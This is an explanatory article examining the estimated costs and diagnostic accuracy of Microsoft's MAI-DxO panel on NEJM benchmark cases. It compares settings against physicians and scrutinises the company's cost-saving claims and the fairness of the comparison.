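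The advantage of a spending limit is that nobody has to put a dollar figure on a wrong diagnosis. A hospital could choose a limit, see how accurate the system is within it, and then adjust the limit. Nori and colleagues did something similar in the preprint and found that accuracy fell further as they tightened the budget.

### The five configurations

The preprint reports results for five versions of MAI-DxO, listed here from most to least frugal. All five share the same structure but differ in which abilities are switched on.

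| Configuration | Can ask questions | Can order tests | Uses the budget tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Answer | No | No | No |
| Question Only | Yes | No | No |
| Budgeted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unconstrained Budget | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ensemble | Yes | Yes | No |

Instant Answer gives a diagnosis from the opening summary alone. This shows how well the model can diagnose a case by recognising a pattern or guessing.

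The Question Only panel, which is limited to questions, may still get some test results. In the Erdheim-Chester case, MAI-DxO got scan findings just by asking, even though the Gatekeeper is supposed to withhold imaging results until someone orders the scan.

The budgeted version of MAI-DxO is the only one that receives a running estimate of costs. It can be run with different spending limits, which result in different costs and levels of accuracy.

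Unconstrained Budget is the standard version. The preprint also calls it "no budget", meaning that the panel has no spending limit. Dr. Stewardship is still on the panel and can veto a test as too expensive for what it would show. The Erdheim-Chester transcript contains this kind of comment on cost, but no prices or running total.

In the Ensemble version, several unconstrained panels work on a case and another panel chooses among their answers. This protects against one panel going wrong early, because another may have followed a different lead. It does little to save money, because each panel orders tests without access to the others' findings. Under the theory, a second panel's tests are worth less once the first panel has the answer, but the second panel can't adjust its orders to reflect that.

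Microsoft's 2026 announcement used a different name for at least one setting. EconoTimes refers to a "cost-optimized version" that diagnosed 81% of the NEJM cases correctly. This seems to be a successor to the Budgeted setting, since Budgeted was the preprint's main way to control costs while still allowing tests.

### Judged in words

The preprint gives no formula for the value of a test and describes no step that calculates that value. It describes Dr. Hypothesis as updating probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", which means using the rule that gave the 82% in the two-disease example. But a language model plays Dr. Hypothesis, and asking it to reason this way does not guarantee that it does the arithmetic. The Erdheim-Chester transcript lists diagnoses in order, without percentages. It describes tests as "cheap" or "essential" but never states what a result would be worth.

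According to 박, Microsoft made a stronger claim in October 2026, saying that MAI-DxO precisely quantifies the expected value and cost of tests to find the best diagnostic path. Taken literally, that would be a value-of-information calculation. The newer version may ask the language model for numerical estimates, but their accuracy would be unknown unless Microsoft had tested them against real patients. The claim is more likely a generous description of the same kind of debate.

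The project page by Nori and colleagues links to code and prompts for the Gatekeeper, the Judge and a basic diagnostic agent, but lists none for the MAI-DxO panel. Outsiders would need the panel's prompts to find out how MAI-DxO decides what to spend.

A test's value depends on how likely each disease is, as well as which is most likely. In the two-disease example, A is more likely than B before the question and remains so if the answer points to A, but the test's value falls from $3,000 to $818. A panel that considered only the order would have no reason to change its mind about the test. MAI-DxO's panel may well have a sense of how much more likely its leading diagnosis is, but the transcript gives no way to check.

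Nori and colleagues also describe the goal slightly differently from the theory. They write that o3 without the panel ordered tests that seemed reasonable instead of those that most reduced uncertainty per dollar. But choosing the test that returns the most per dollar can mean choosing one with a smaller net benefit. Suppose a doctor can order only one of two tests, a $100 test worth $300 or a $1,500 test worth $3,000. The $100 test returns $3 per dollar spent and the $1,500 test returns $2, but after subtracting the price, the patient gains $200 from the $100 test and $1,500 from the other.

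A test may also remove a lot of uncertainty without making any difference to the patient, for example when it distinguishes two diseases with the same treatment. SDBench sometimes rewards such a test anyway because it scores whether the disease is named correctly. The Judge's tolerance for minor omissions partly offsets this.

Judging in words lets the panel take into account that a test is invasive or slow, which the dollar estimates in SDBench capture poorly. The panel can also consider a disease that nobody put in a database. A precise calculation, meanwhile, would be no better than the probabilities that went into it. But the verbal approach has no setting that a hospital could adjust, such as how heavily to weigh a missed diagnosis, and it leaves no record of the estimates that a doctor could check afterwards.

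### The question about hand sanitizer

The preprint's best example of weighing a test's cost against what it would reveal is the hand-sanitizer case. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis for $795, while off-the-shelf o3 spent $3,431 and reached the wrong one.

The panel's advantage began in the first round, when Dr. Hypothesis noticed when the symptoms had started and suggested that the patient might have been exposed to something toxic in the hospital. This prompted the question about hand sanitizer. Blood tests then found raised acetone, which the body makes when it breaks down one of the alcohols used in sanitizers. At least $300 of the bill was for the visit, so the tests cost no more than $495.

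In this case, the theory strongly favours asking first. If the panel had thought there was only a 5% chance of this kind of poisoning, and a wrong diagnosis again cost $10,000, an honest answer would have been worth up to $500. Asking one more question added nothing to the price of the visit. A brain MRI at $557, the middle price in the compilation of negotiated rates, would have to prevent a wrong diagnosis in about one of every 18 such patients to justify its cost.

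But this calculation can only include possibilities the panel has thought of. If hand sanitizer had not occurred to them, the panel would have had no reason to ask about it, however carefully they weighed the price of an MRI. Much of the saving in this case came from having the right idea early, and that owed more to Dr. Hypothesis than to Dr. Stewardship.

Nori and colleagues found the hand-sanitizer case while reviewing examples where MAI-DxO and off-the-shelf o3 disagreed. They report that MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its own leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 tended to keep its first diagnosis. The case shows this pattern clearly, but they picked it as an illustration, so its saving is a poor guide to the saving in a typical case.

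The two systems also had different instructions. The short prompt for o3 told it to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and never mentioned cost. MAI-DxO had a role devoted to cost. Some of the $2,636 difference between their bills may exist because only MAI-DxO was instructed to save money.

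## What MAI-DxO and the physicians spent

In the *Science* study, physicians with access to references spent an average of $4,725 on each NEJM case. MAI-DxO spent an average of $5,431 in its most accurate setting, about 15% more. In two cheaper settings, it spent about 53% and 72% less than the physicians, and its accuracy was only a few percentage points lower than in its most accurate setting.

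| | Accuracy | Average estimated cost per case | Compared with open-book physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-book physicians | 36.1% | $4,725 | |
| GPT-5 off the shelf | 78.9% | $8,409 | 78% more |
| MAI-DxO, no spending limit | 83.2% | $5,431 | 15% more |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 80.9% | $2,241 | 53% less |
| MAI-DxO, cheapest setting | 79.6% | $1,303 | 72% less |

The $2,241 setting used the budget tracker, as DoNews describes it, and the $1,303 setting presumably had a tighter limit.

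For every 100 cases, the physicians would spend $472,500 and get 36 right. MAI-DxO without a limit would spend $543,100 and get 83 right, and in its cheapest setting it would spend $130,300 and get 80 right.

GPT-5 on its own was the most expensive of the five. Putting it inside MAI-DxO cut the average bill by $2,978, or 35%, to $5,431 and raised accuracy by about four points. That was still modestly more than the physicians spent.

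DoNews says the bill covers visits as well as tests, which suggests the *Science* version kept the preprint's visit fee. If the fee is still $300, one visit is 23% of the bill in the cheapest setting and 6% of the physicians' bill. That would leave about $1,000 a case for tests in the cheapest setting, roughly the price of the chest CT and the soft-tissue biopsy in the sample bill above.

The closed-book physicians got 22.3% of the cases right, but DoNews gives a cost only for the open-book group. Using references could have raised or lowered spending, because a doctor who looks up a rare disease may order the test for it or may learn that a planned test is pointless. In the preprint, physicians who spent more tended to be more accurate, which is weak evidence that the closed-book group spent less.

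### Microsoft's "less than half"

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results on the day the paper came out. According to EconoTimes, the company said that a cost-optimized version reached 81% accuracy at less than half the estimated cost of "comparison systems". That phrase could mean the physicians, GPT-5 alone, or both. 박 instead reports the claim as a reduction to a half or a third of the cost of existing systems.

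The 81% figure must refer to the $2,241 setting, the only one with that accuracy. Its cost was 47% of the open-book physicians', 41% of MAI-DxO's without a limit and 27% of GPT-5's. "Less than half" is true of all three, but the physicians are the most likely comparison. If the company had meant GPT-5 alone, it could have claimed a saving of nearly three quarters. DoNews also compares the $2,241 directly with the physicians' $4,725.

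The version in 박's report fits this reading too. The "half" matches the physicians, and the "third" could loosely describe the 27%. The preprint's abstract contained a claim of the same form, with a percentage saving against physicians and a larger one against o3 alone.

So the claim is correct for the $2,241 setting and the open-book physicians, but only narrowly. Twice $2,241 is $4,482, so MAI-DxO spent more than half as much as the closed-book physicians if they spent at least 6% less than the open-book group.

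The MAI-DxO setting that reached the headline accuracy of 83% had higher test costs than the physicians. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) summarises the study as finding higher accuracy than generalist physicians along with lower estimated test costs, which is true of the cheaper settings. 박 gives both the 83% and the saving without mentioning that they come from different settings.

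### What the last few points of accuracy cost

All three MAI-DxO settings lie on the accuracy-cost frontier, because no other result in the table is both cheaper and more accurate than any of them. GPT-5 on its own is not on the frontier, because every MAI-DxO setting was cheaper and more accurate. The open-book physicians are off it only because the cheaper MAI-DxO settings beat them on both measures. MAI-DxO without a limit was far more accurate than these physicians but cost more, so it doesn't rule them out. The closed-book physicians could be on the frontier only if they spent less than $1,303 a case.

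Extra accuracy along the frontier quickly becomes expensive. With 304 cases, the three accuracy figures correspond to 242, 246 and 253 correct diagnoses. Going from the $1,303 setting to the $2,241 one costs $938 more per case and gains four diagnoses. Over all 304 cases, that is about $285,000, or $71,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. Removing the limit altogether adds another $3,190 per case, more than doubling the cost, and raises accuracy by 2.3 points. That gains seven more diagnoses, at about $139,000 each.

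A hospital willing to put a dollar figure on a wrong diagnosis could use those prices to choose a setting. If the figure is below about $71,000, the cheapest setting is best. If it is above about $139,000, removing the limit is worth the cost. Some of the NEJM patients had diseases for which a missed diagnosis could plausibly do that much harm, but many others did not.

The same unlimited setting seems good value compared with the physicians, and poor value only compared with cheaper versions of MAI-DxO. In every 100 cases, it gets 47 more diagnoses right than the physicians and costs $70,600 more, or about $1,500 for each extra correct diagnosis. A hospital choosing between it and the physicians would have little reason to object to the 15%.

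The differences of four and seven diagnoses are also small and may be partly luck. In the preprint, MAI-DxO without a budget solved ten more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, and Nori and colleagues did not find that difference statistically significant. A gain of seven could therefore also be noise, in which case the extra $3,190 a case bought little or nothing. Luck would be a much more likely explanation if each setting solved dozens of cases that the other missed than if the unlimited setting solved everything the $2,241 setting solved plus seven more.

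Neither DoNews nor Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French account of the study, gives confidence intervals, but a rough calculation suggests that MAI-DxO's lead in accuracy is too large to be sampling error. With 304 cases, a score of about 80% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 4.5 percentage points either way, and MAI-DxO leads the open-book physicians by more than 43 points in every setting.

Spending is harder to judge because a few very expensive cases can shift an average. If the standard deviation of MAI-DxO's bills without a limit were about equal to their average, $5,431, the 95% margin of error on that average would be about $610 either way. The $706 gap with the physicians is only slightly larger than that margin, before allowing for any uncertainty in the physicians' own average. That average may rest on fewer cases, as it did in the preprint, where the physicians attempted only 56.

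A safer reading of "15% more" is therefore "about the same or somewhat more". The saving in the $2,241 setting is more certain, because on the same assumption the margin of error on its average would be about $250, a tenth of the $2,484 gap.

### Cost per correct diagnosis

Dividing the average cost by the accuracy gives the cost per correct diagnosis. For the physicians, this is $4,725 divided by 0.361, or about $13,100. For MAI-DxO, it is about $6,500 without a limit, $2,800 in the cheaper setting and $1,600 in the cheapest. Even without a limit, MAI-DxO costs about half as much per correct diagnosis as the physicians, although it costs more per patient.

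The ratio is popular because it combines accuracy and spending in one number, but it leaves out the harm caused by a wrong diagnosis. A misdiagnosed patient adds only the price of the tests to total spending.

Cost per correct diagnosis can make a bad system look excellent. The Question Only version of MAI-DxO costs $300 a case under the preprint's rules. If it got only 20% of cases right, it would cost $1,500 per correct diagnosis, which is less than any result in the *Science* table.

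Adding a charge for each wrong diagnosis fixes the problem, but requires choosing how large the charge should be. The table below uses charges of $10,000, as in the two-disease example, and $200,000. The last two columns give the average test cost plus the average cost of errors.

| | Cost per correct diagnosis | Cost per patient if an error costs $10,000 | Cost per patient if an error costs $200,000 |
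|---|---|---|---|
| Open-book physicians | $13,100 | $11,100 | $132,500 |
| GPT-5 off the shelf | $10,700 | $10,500 | $50,600 |
| MAI-DxO, no spending limit | $6,500 | $7,100 | $39,000 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | $2,800 | $4,200 | $40,400 |
| MAI-DxO, cheapest setting | $1,600 | $3,300 | $42,100 |

If each error is counted as costing $10,000, the order is the same as for cost per correct diagnosis. At $200,000, the unlimited setting becomes the best of the three and the cheapest becomes the worst, though the differences are small.

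The physicians come last in every column. Once errors carry a substantial cost, they add far more to the physicians' total than tests do, because the physicians were wrong on 64% of cases, compared with 17% to 20% for MAI-DxO. At $10,000 per error, GPT-5 on its own barely beats the physicians, because its spending on tests offsets most of what it saves by being right more often.

### A newer model and the emergency cases

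Microsoft repeated the NEJM test with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Begeek reports that GPT-5.5 alone was right about 72% of the time, which is worse than GPT-5. Inside MAI-DxO, it was right almost 87% of the time and spent slightly less than on its own. The panel therefore mainly improved GPT-5.5's accuracy, whereas with GPT-5 it had mainly cut spending and added a little accuracy.

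This makes it hard to generalize about how much MAI-DxO saves. The 35% reduction applies to GPT-5, and a hospital that switched to the next version, GPT-5.5, would have seen a much smaller one. Begeek gives no dollar figures for GPT-5.5, so the costs with that model can't be compared with the physicians' $4,725.

These runs probably had no spending limit. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) reproduces Microsoft's chart of each model's accuracy gains, with a caption that specifies MAI-DxO with no budget constraint. Сизов adds that Microsoft tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek and got the best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

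Weaker models gained more from the panel but did not match stronger ones. According to Begeek, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.4% to almost 69% with the panel, about ten points below GPT-5 without it. Gemini's accuracy without the panel was already higher than the open-book physicians'.

On the 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%. Begeek reports that the panel made almost no difference to GPT-5's accuracy or costs on these cases, and that the benefit with GPT-5.5 also disappeared. So the saving over the off-the-shelf model, nearly $3,000 a case on the NEJM set, did not appear in the cases that look most like ordinary hospital work.

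A spending limit might still save money on emergency cases, since GPT-5 may well order some unnecessary tests. But the savings and the loss of accuracy would have to be measured on those cases, because the figures for the $2,241 and $1,303 settings come from the NEJM cases.

Neither Begeek nor DoNews gives the physicians' costs on the emergency cases, or a dollar figure for MAI-DxO. For a hospital, these are the most important numbers missing from their accounts, because emergency patients are far more common than patients with diseases suited to a teaching series. A small saving on each emergency patient could add up to more than a large saving on a few rare cases. We can't assume that the 53% applies to emergency cases, because the physicians did better on them, and simpler cases may have needed fewer tests, which would leave less to cut.

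### The 2025 figures

The preprint had found much the same pattern with o3 as the underlying model, at prices from a different list.

| | Accuracy | Average estimated cost per case | Compared with physicians | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | | $14,900 |
| GPT-4o off the shelf | 49.3% | $2,745 | 7% less | $5,600 |
| o3 off the shelf | 78.6% | $7,850 | 165% more | $10,000 |
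| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 | 19% less | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 60% more | $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 | 142% more | $8,400 |

Of the three MAI-DxO settings, only the budgeted one cost less than the physicians, by 19%, compared with 53% for the $2,241 setting in *Science*. The model, the prices and the physicians' access to references all changed between the two versions, so the difference may not be due only to a better system. If physicians spend more when they can consult references, part of the larger saving comes from comparing MAI-DxO with physicians who spent more.

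GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also spent less than the physicians, even without a panel or an instruction to save money. Nori and colleagues point out that it was more accurate and spent less than even the most accurate physician, who got 41% of cases right, so the physicians were off the frontier of accuracy and cost even without MAI-DxO in the comparison.

Among the off-the-shelf models, accuracy mostly rose with spending. Those that ordered few tests got 30% to 50% of cases right, and those that reached 70% to 79% spent about $4,000 to $7,900. There were exceptions, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spent less and was more accurate than Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. Nori and colleagues call the low spending of the weaker models a "false economy", because these models considered too few diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the correct diagnosis.

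In the preprint, lifting the budget limit added six correct diagnoses over the 304 cases, at about $119,000 each. Moving from there to the ensemble added eleven more, at about $68,000 each. The last gains in accuracy therefore cost less per diagnosis than the earlier ones, whereas in *Science* they cost more. The exact costs in both versions are not very reliable, because each step added so few diagnoses. In both, though, an extra correct diagnosis cost tens of thousands of dollars or more once accuracy was near 80%.

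The preprint's main comparison also slightly understates how much more MAI-DxO spent than the physicians in the unlimited setting, because the $4,735 is an average over all 304 cases. On the 56 cases the physicians attempted, MAI-DxO spent an average of $5,084, which is 72% more than they did, not 60%. When the team made it request one thing at a time, as the physicians did, its average fell to $3,991. In this comparison, the most like-for-like in the preprint, MAI-DxO still spent 35% more than the physicians, with an accuracy of 83.9%.

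Microsoft's publicity also did not distinguish between MAI-DxO's settings. In June 2025, King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, and in the next sentence that it reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. The ensemble setting achieved the 85%, and it spent more than twice as much per patient as the physicians did. For that setting, "cost-effectively" is defensible if it refers to cost per correct diagnosis, which was $8,400 for the ensemble and $14,900 for the physicians, but not if it means lower spending per patient.

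The preprint's abstract is more precise but has a similar omission. It correctly pairs the savings of 20% compared with physicians and 70% compared with o3 with the 80% accuracy of the budgeted setting. It then reports 85.5% accuracy for the maximum-accuracy configuration without giving its cost of $7,184, which appears in the body of the paper.

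## Why the cheaper settings cost less, and whether the comparison is fair

In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO reportedly asked patients an average of 25.5 questions before ordering its first test, compared with 5.6 for the physicians. Extra questions at that stage are free in SDBench, and a good answer can make a test unnecessary.

It is unclear which setting the 25.5 describes. In the preprint, all the settings shared the same underlying panel, so the counts may have been similar wherever the panel could both ask and test. If they were, long questioning can't fully explain the savings, because the panel without a spending limit spent 15% more than the physicians. The cheaper settings also had a limit, which led the panel to cancel tests.

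### The price of going back to the patient

Each return to questioning after a test costs another $300, so the order of questions and tests can change the bill. Suppose two doctors each ask a patient 12 questions and order the same three tests, at the prices in the sample bill above. The first doctor asks all 12 questions before ordering any tests, while the second asks four questions before each test.

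| | All questions first | Questions before each test |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | $300 | $900 |
| Blood count | $80 | $80 |
| Chest CT | $422 | $422 |
| Soft-tissue biopsy | $493 | $493 |
| **Total** | **$1,295** | **$1,895** |

The second bill is 46% higher for the same questions and tests. The first doctor's bill would still be $1,295 if the doctor had asked 25 questions instead of 12.

This is a reasonable model of a clinic, where a new result may mean another appointment, but not of a hospital ward, where a doctor can return to the bedside for a few minutes. Results also raise questions that nobody would have thought of at the start, so the second doctor's approach is often better medicine. In this example, it would also be cheaper if the second round of answers made both the third round and one of the two tests, the biopsy or the CT, unnecessary. The bill would be $1,102 without the biopsy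 or $1,173 without the CT.

But this rule probably added little to the physicians' costs. Physicians in the preprint asked an average of 6.6 questions per case. If those in *Science* asked about as many, only about one question came after the first test, adding at most one extra visit per case on average. The physicians spent $4,725, which is $2,484 more than the $2,241 setting. Repeat visits would explain no more than about an eighth of that difference, and the rest has to come from the tests.

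### Questions in place of tests

Nori and colleagues describe how the panel saved money by asking questions. Dr. Stewardship made the panel consider whether it could get the same information for less, particularly by asking the patient, but did not reject expensive tests outright.

Questioning the patient should work best when the cause is something the patient did, ate or took. In the hand-sanitizer and scurvy cases, a question about drinking sanitizer or eating fruit can point to a cheap blood test that confirms the diagnosis. Questions should work less well for diseases that doctors can identify only from tissue. In the Erdheim-Chester case, MAI-DxO asked 15 questions and still needed a biopsy.

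Questions can also produce test results for free, as MAI-DxO's question about recent scans did in that case. A participant who ordered a chest CT instead would have paid for a finding already in the file. In a real hospital, the earlier scans would normally be in the patient's record, so a doctor wouldn't have to think to ask about them. The rule therefore favours participants who ask more questions, as MAI-DxO did.

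The answers are also better than most patients could give. The transcript marks nine of the 15 answers as invented by the Gatekeeper, including a list of six medicines with doses and approximate start dates. The woman also reported urinating eight to ten times a day and passing 300 to 400 ml each time. Real patients forget medicines, and few measure their urine. MAI-DxO relied on questions more than the physicians did, so it gained more from such detailed answers.

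### What an extra question would have to cost

MAI-DxO asked about 20 more questions than the physicians before its first test. If the 25.5 figure applies to the $2,241 setting, each extra question would have to cost about $125 to erase the $2,484 gap. For the cheapest setting, each would have to cost about $172.

A single question from MAI-DxO can ask about many symptoms. One in the Erdheim-Chester case asked about joint pain, morning stiffness, muscle weakness, rashes, fingers that change colour in the cold, sensitivity to light, and swelling or pain in the salivary glands. A doctor might need three minutes to go through these with a patient. At that pace, $125 a question comes to $2,500 an hour, which is much more than a doctor's time plausibly costs. The extra questions would take about an hour, so at $300 an hour they would cost about $300, cutting the saving from 53% to 46%.

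So the saving remains when a clinician's time is counted as a cost. But in the preprint, the budgeted setting cost only $567 less than the physicians, so an extra hour of a doctor's time at the same rate would have offset more than half of the saving.

If patients answered the system directly, clinicians would spend little time on the questions, but at three minutes each, 25 questions would still take patients an hour and a quarter. That may be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise have a biopsy, but it is a lot to ask of a person who is confused or short of breath. In an emergency, a blood test may be quicker than the interview.

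### What the spending limit removed

The $2,241 setting cost $3,190 less than MAI-DxO without a limit, enough to pay for seven chest CTs at $422 each. The difference is more than ten visit fees, so most of it must again come from tests. Accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, which suggests that most of the tests the panel gave up were not needed to name the disease.

The tests that the cheaper settings skip may still be needed to treat the disease. SDBench gives full marks for the right diagnosis without requiring proof. A panel close to its spending limit can skip the biopsy, name the most likely disease and, if it is right, score as well as a panel that confirmed the diagnosis. A hospital would usually want the biopsy before starting cancer treatment, so somebody would pay for it later.

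Adding a $493 biopsy to every case in the $2,241 setting would raise the average to $2,734, which is 42% less than the physicians spent. This adjustment is too large, since many of these cases would already include a biopsy or not need one. The missing confirmation makes the cheaper settings look better compared with MAI-DxO without a limit. It could favor either side in the comparison with physicians, because they could also guess without proof, and the patients they misdiagnosed would also have needed further tests.

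### Whether anyone asked the physicians to save money

Microsoft designed MAI-DxO to account for cost through the Dr. Stewardship role, the prompt at the end of a case, and, in the budgeted version, the budget tracker.

The preprint does not mention showing the physicians prices, explaining the $300 visit to them or asking them to keep costs down. The only instructions it describes are to avoid outside resources and to complete as many cases as possible. Nori and colleagues write that the physicians took part in the same way as an AI agent. The physicians could take the same actions in the simulation, but they apparently had a different goal.

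If the *Science* study used similar instructions, they favour MAI-DxO on cost and may be the most serious problem with the spending comparison. Doctors who don't know that spending counts have little reason to limit the tests they order in a simulation, since there are no insurers to refuse a scan or patients who fear needles.

Off-the-shelf GPT-5 spent 78% more than the physicians. Assuming it had the same kind of basic prompt as the models in the preprint, which did not mention cost, the physicians spent much less when neither was told to save money. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports a similar pattern outside SDBench. Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by the models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians.

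Running GPT-5 inside the panel cut its test costs by 35%. If telling the physicians to economise had cut their spending by the same percentage, they would have spent about $3,050, still 36% more than the $2,241 setting. They would have needed a 53% cut to match it. In the 2025 preprint, a 19% cut would have been enough, so its claim of a saving is much weaker than the 2026 claim. In either case, the physicians might have solved fewer cases if they had ordered fewer tests.

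The request to complete as many cases as possible also gave physicians in SDBench a reason to order tests instead of asking more questions. Physicians in the preprint made about 14 requests per case in just under 12 minutes, or one every 51 seconds. At that pace, 20 more questions would have added 17 minutes and more than doubled the time per case. A doctor doing 36 cases would have gone from about seven hours of work to more than 17. Ordering a CT took no longer than typing a question, and the result came back at once. In a hospital, a scan takes much longer than a question, so saving time would not be a reason to order one.

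Microsoft's team also had 248 cases on which to refine MAI-DxO's instructions, while the physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right and so couldn't adjust their approach. MAI-DxO's results on the 56 held-back cases are good evidence that the team did not tune it to particular patients. But they don't rule out tuning to the price rules, because those cases used the same $300 price for a visit.

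### Different cases

In the preprint, the physicians attempted only the 56 most recent NEJM cases. Without a spending limit, MAI-DxO spent about 9% more per case on these than on the other 248. It averaged $5,084 on the 56 and $4,735 on all 304, which implies an average of about $4,656 on the rest.

This favours the AI on cost. It slightly favours the physicians on accuracy, because the AI systems tended to score higher on those 56 cases than on the full set. If the *Science* version kept the same arrangement, and the $2,241 rose by 7%, the increase from $4,735 to $5,084, it would become about $2,406. The saving would shrink from 53% to 49%, so the AI would cost slightly more than half as much as the physicians, rather than Microsoft's "less than half". A spending limit would probably make the increase smaller, since it reduces spending most on expensive cases.

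Nori and colleagues also plotted results for the 56 cases separately, and MAI-DxO still led the off-the-shelf models in both accuracy and cost. The 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses on these cases, a fairly large sample of about 14 per case. Each saw the cases in a random order, so none could choose the easy ones. Many attempts at the same 56 cases are still weaker evidence of typical spending than attempts at hundreds of different cases would be.

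### One request at a time

The physicians made one request at a time, for usability reasons according to the preprint, while MAI-DxO sent requests in batches. Limiting MAI-DxO to single requests cut its average cost on the 56 held-back cases from $5,084 to $3,991 without changing its accuracy.

Seeing each result before ordering the next test saves money, but ordering tests one at a time also makes it easier to go back to questioning and incur another visit fee. Spending still fell by $1,093, so any extra fees were smaller than the savings elsewhere, at least for this model and these cases.

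This mismatch favours the physicians on cost, and it matters most for the setting without a limit. If single requests saved GPT-5 the same proportion, its average in *Science* would fall from $5,431, which is 15% above the physicians' $4,725, to about $4,263, which is 10% below. Adding back 7% for the difference in cases brings it to about $4,578, about 3% below the physicians' average. The extra spending in the most accurate setting may therefore come entirely from how Microsoft ran the comparison. However, these adjustments rest on 56 cases and an older model, and in the preprint MAI-DxO spent 35% more than the physicians even with single requests.

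The cheaper settings would probably gain less, because the panel has already dropped some of the tests that single requests would make unnecessary.

Nori and colleagues kept the batches because clinicians who reviewed the benchmark considered them closer to normal practice, but the same reason applies to the physicians. Letting the physicians order in batches too would have made the comparison fairer and more realistic, and would probably have raised the cost of their tests.

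### Generalists without a hospital

According to 박, the technology news site TechCrunch objected that the physicians in the study were internists or general practitioners, while in real hospitals specialists or teams of doctors handle such difficult cases. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) makes the same point. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, written about the preprint, also notes that the doctors could not refer patients to specialists.

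Nori and colleagues agree that expecting one doctor to master every such case is unrealistic. In their example, a primary care doctor forms a first idea of what is wrong with a patient who has an undiagnosed cancer, then refers the patient to an oncologist, who oversees the advanced tests. The researchers leave open whether AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital-like team.

The choice of generalists clearly favours the AI on accuracy, but it could favour either side on cost. A specialist might go straight to the decisive test and skip several others. A generalist who could refer the patient might also stop ordering tests sooner, whereas physicians in SDBench could finish a hard case only by investigating further or guessing.

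But consulting three specialists at SDBench's fee of $300 each would add $900, or 19% of the physicians' average bill. In the preprint, more accurate physicians tended to spend more, although the pattern was loose, so a team that solved more cases might also spend more than the generalists did.

The comparison is more natural for a remote clinic with no specialists to call on, where Nori and colleagues see some of the greatest potential. But the dollar figures fit such a clinic less well, because it may have no MRI scanner or pathologist. They list the local availability of tests as something a practical system would have to consider.

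### Invented results

The Gatekeeper's invented results probably lower everyone's testing costs, because they fit the case and rarely make a participant repeat a test. If the biopsy in the Erdheim-Chester case had been inconclusive, the panel might have needed a second one, costing at least another $493.

It is hard to tell whether the invented results help MAI-DxO or the physicians more. MAI-DxO generates many questions and so receives many invented answers, and it gets a clear result when it requests the right confirmatory test. The physicians benefit when an unnecessary test comes back normal instead of showing a harmless spot that leads to another scan. Counting how many of each side's results came from the original case files would help settle this.

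Nori and colleagues defend the use of invented results, arguing that the earlier reply, "Not Available", revealed too much about the original work-up. That reply could also have saved participants money by steering them away from unproductive tests. Physicians reviewed the Gatekeeper's replies mainly for leaks, so their review does little to show how invented results affected spending.

### Patients with nothing to find

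Every NEJM patient had a disease to find, so another test always had some chance of finding it. In ordinary practice, many patients have minor complaints that go away, and the best decision is often to order no tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know whether the gains on hard cases would carry over to everyday ones. The emergency cases in *Science* only partly address this, because they exclude patients who were sent home rather than admitted.

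This could matter more for total spending than the NEJM results. If five of every 100 patients resembled the NEJM cases and the other 95 had nothing seriously wrong, the $2,241 setting would save $2,484 on each of the five, or $12,420 in total. Spending $131 more than a physician on each of the other 95 would erase that saving, and two extra blood counts per patient, at $80 each, would exceed that amount.

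Leaving out healthy patients could favour either MAI-DxO or the physicians. MAI-DxO might well order more tests than a physician for these patients, because the panel is supposed to diagnose only once its certainty passes a threshold, which it may never reach if there is no disease to find. A spending limit would only partly help, since a limit high enough for a difficult case still allows many needless tests in an easy one. But a system that starts with 25 questions might rule out disease from the answers and order no tests, while a hurried doctor sends the patient for a scan.

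박 reports that Microsoft has begun a clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, involving real patients in the emergency department and the hospital. If the study includes people who go home without a serious diagnosis, it could measure how many tests MAI-DxO would order for them.

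## Whether AI orders cheaper care in other studies

Outside Microsoft's benchmark, the evidence that AI orders cheaper care is weak. In an autumn 2026 study of 200 patient visits, language models recommended tests and referrals worth $314 a visit, 3.2 times the $97 of care that the treating physicians recorded. A second team found that models nearly always advise against tests that medical societies consider wasteful. A third team ran MAI-DxO on other cases, where it usually cost more than the same language model without its panel.

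### What the models added to an ordinary visit

Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford and their colleagues published the study that reported the 3.2-times figure in *NEJM AI*. They gave 24 AI systems 200 real clinical notes from outpatient and emergency visits in the United States. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), each system read what the patient presented with and wrote its own plan, which the researchers compared with the plan in the physician's note.

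Twenty of the systems were general-purpose models and four were built for medicine. The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection of notes by practising clinicians, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Separate language models picked out the orders in both sets of plans and priced them at 2026 Medicare rates, which are usually well below hospitals' published list prices.

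| Average per visit | Physicians | General-purpose models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 | 2.5 |
| Referrals | $26 | $138 | 5.3 |
| **Total** | **$97** | **$314** | **3.2** |
| New medicines | 0.59 | 1.14 | 1.9 |

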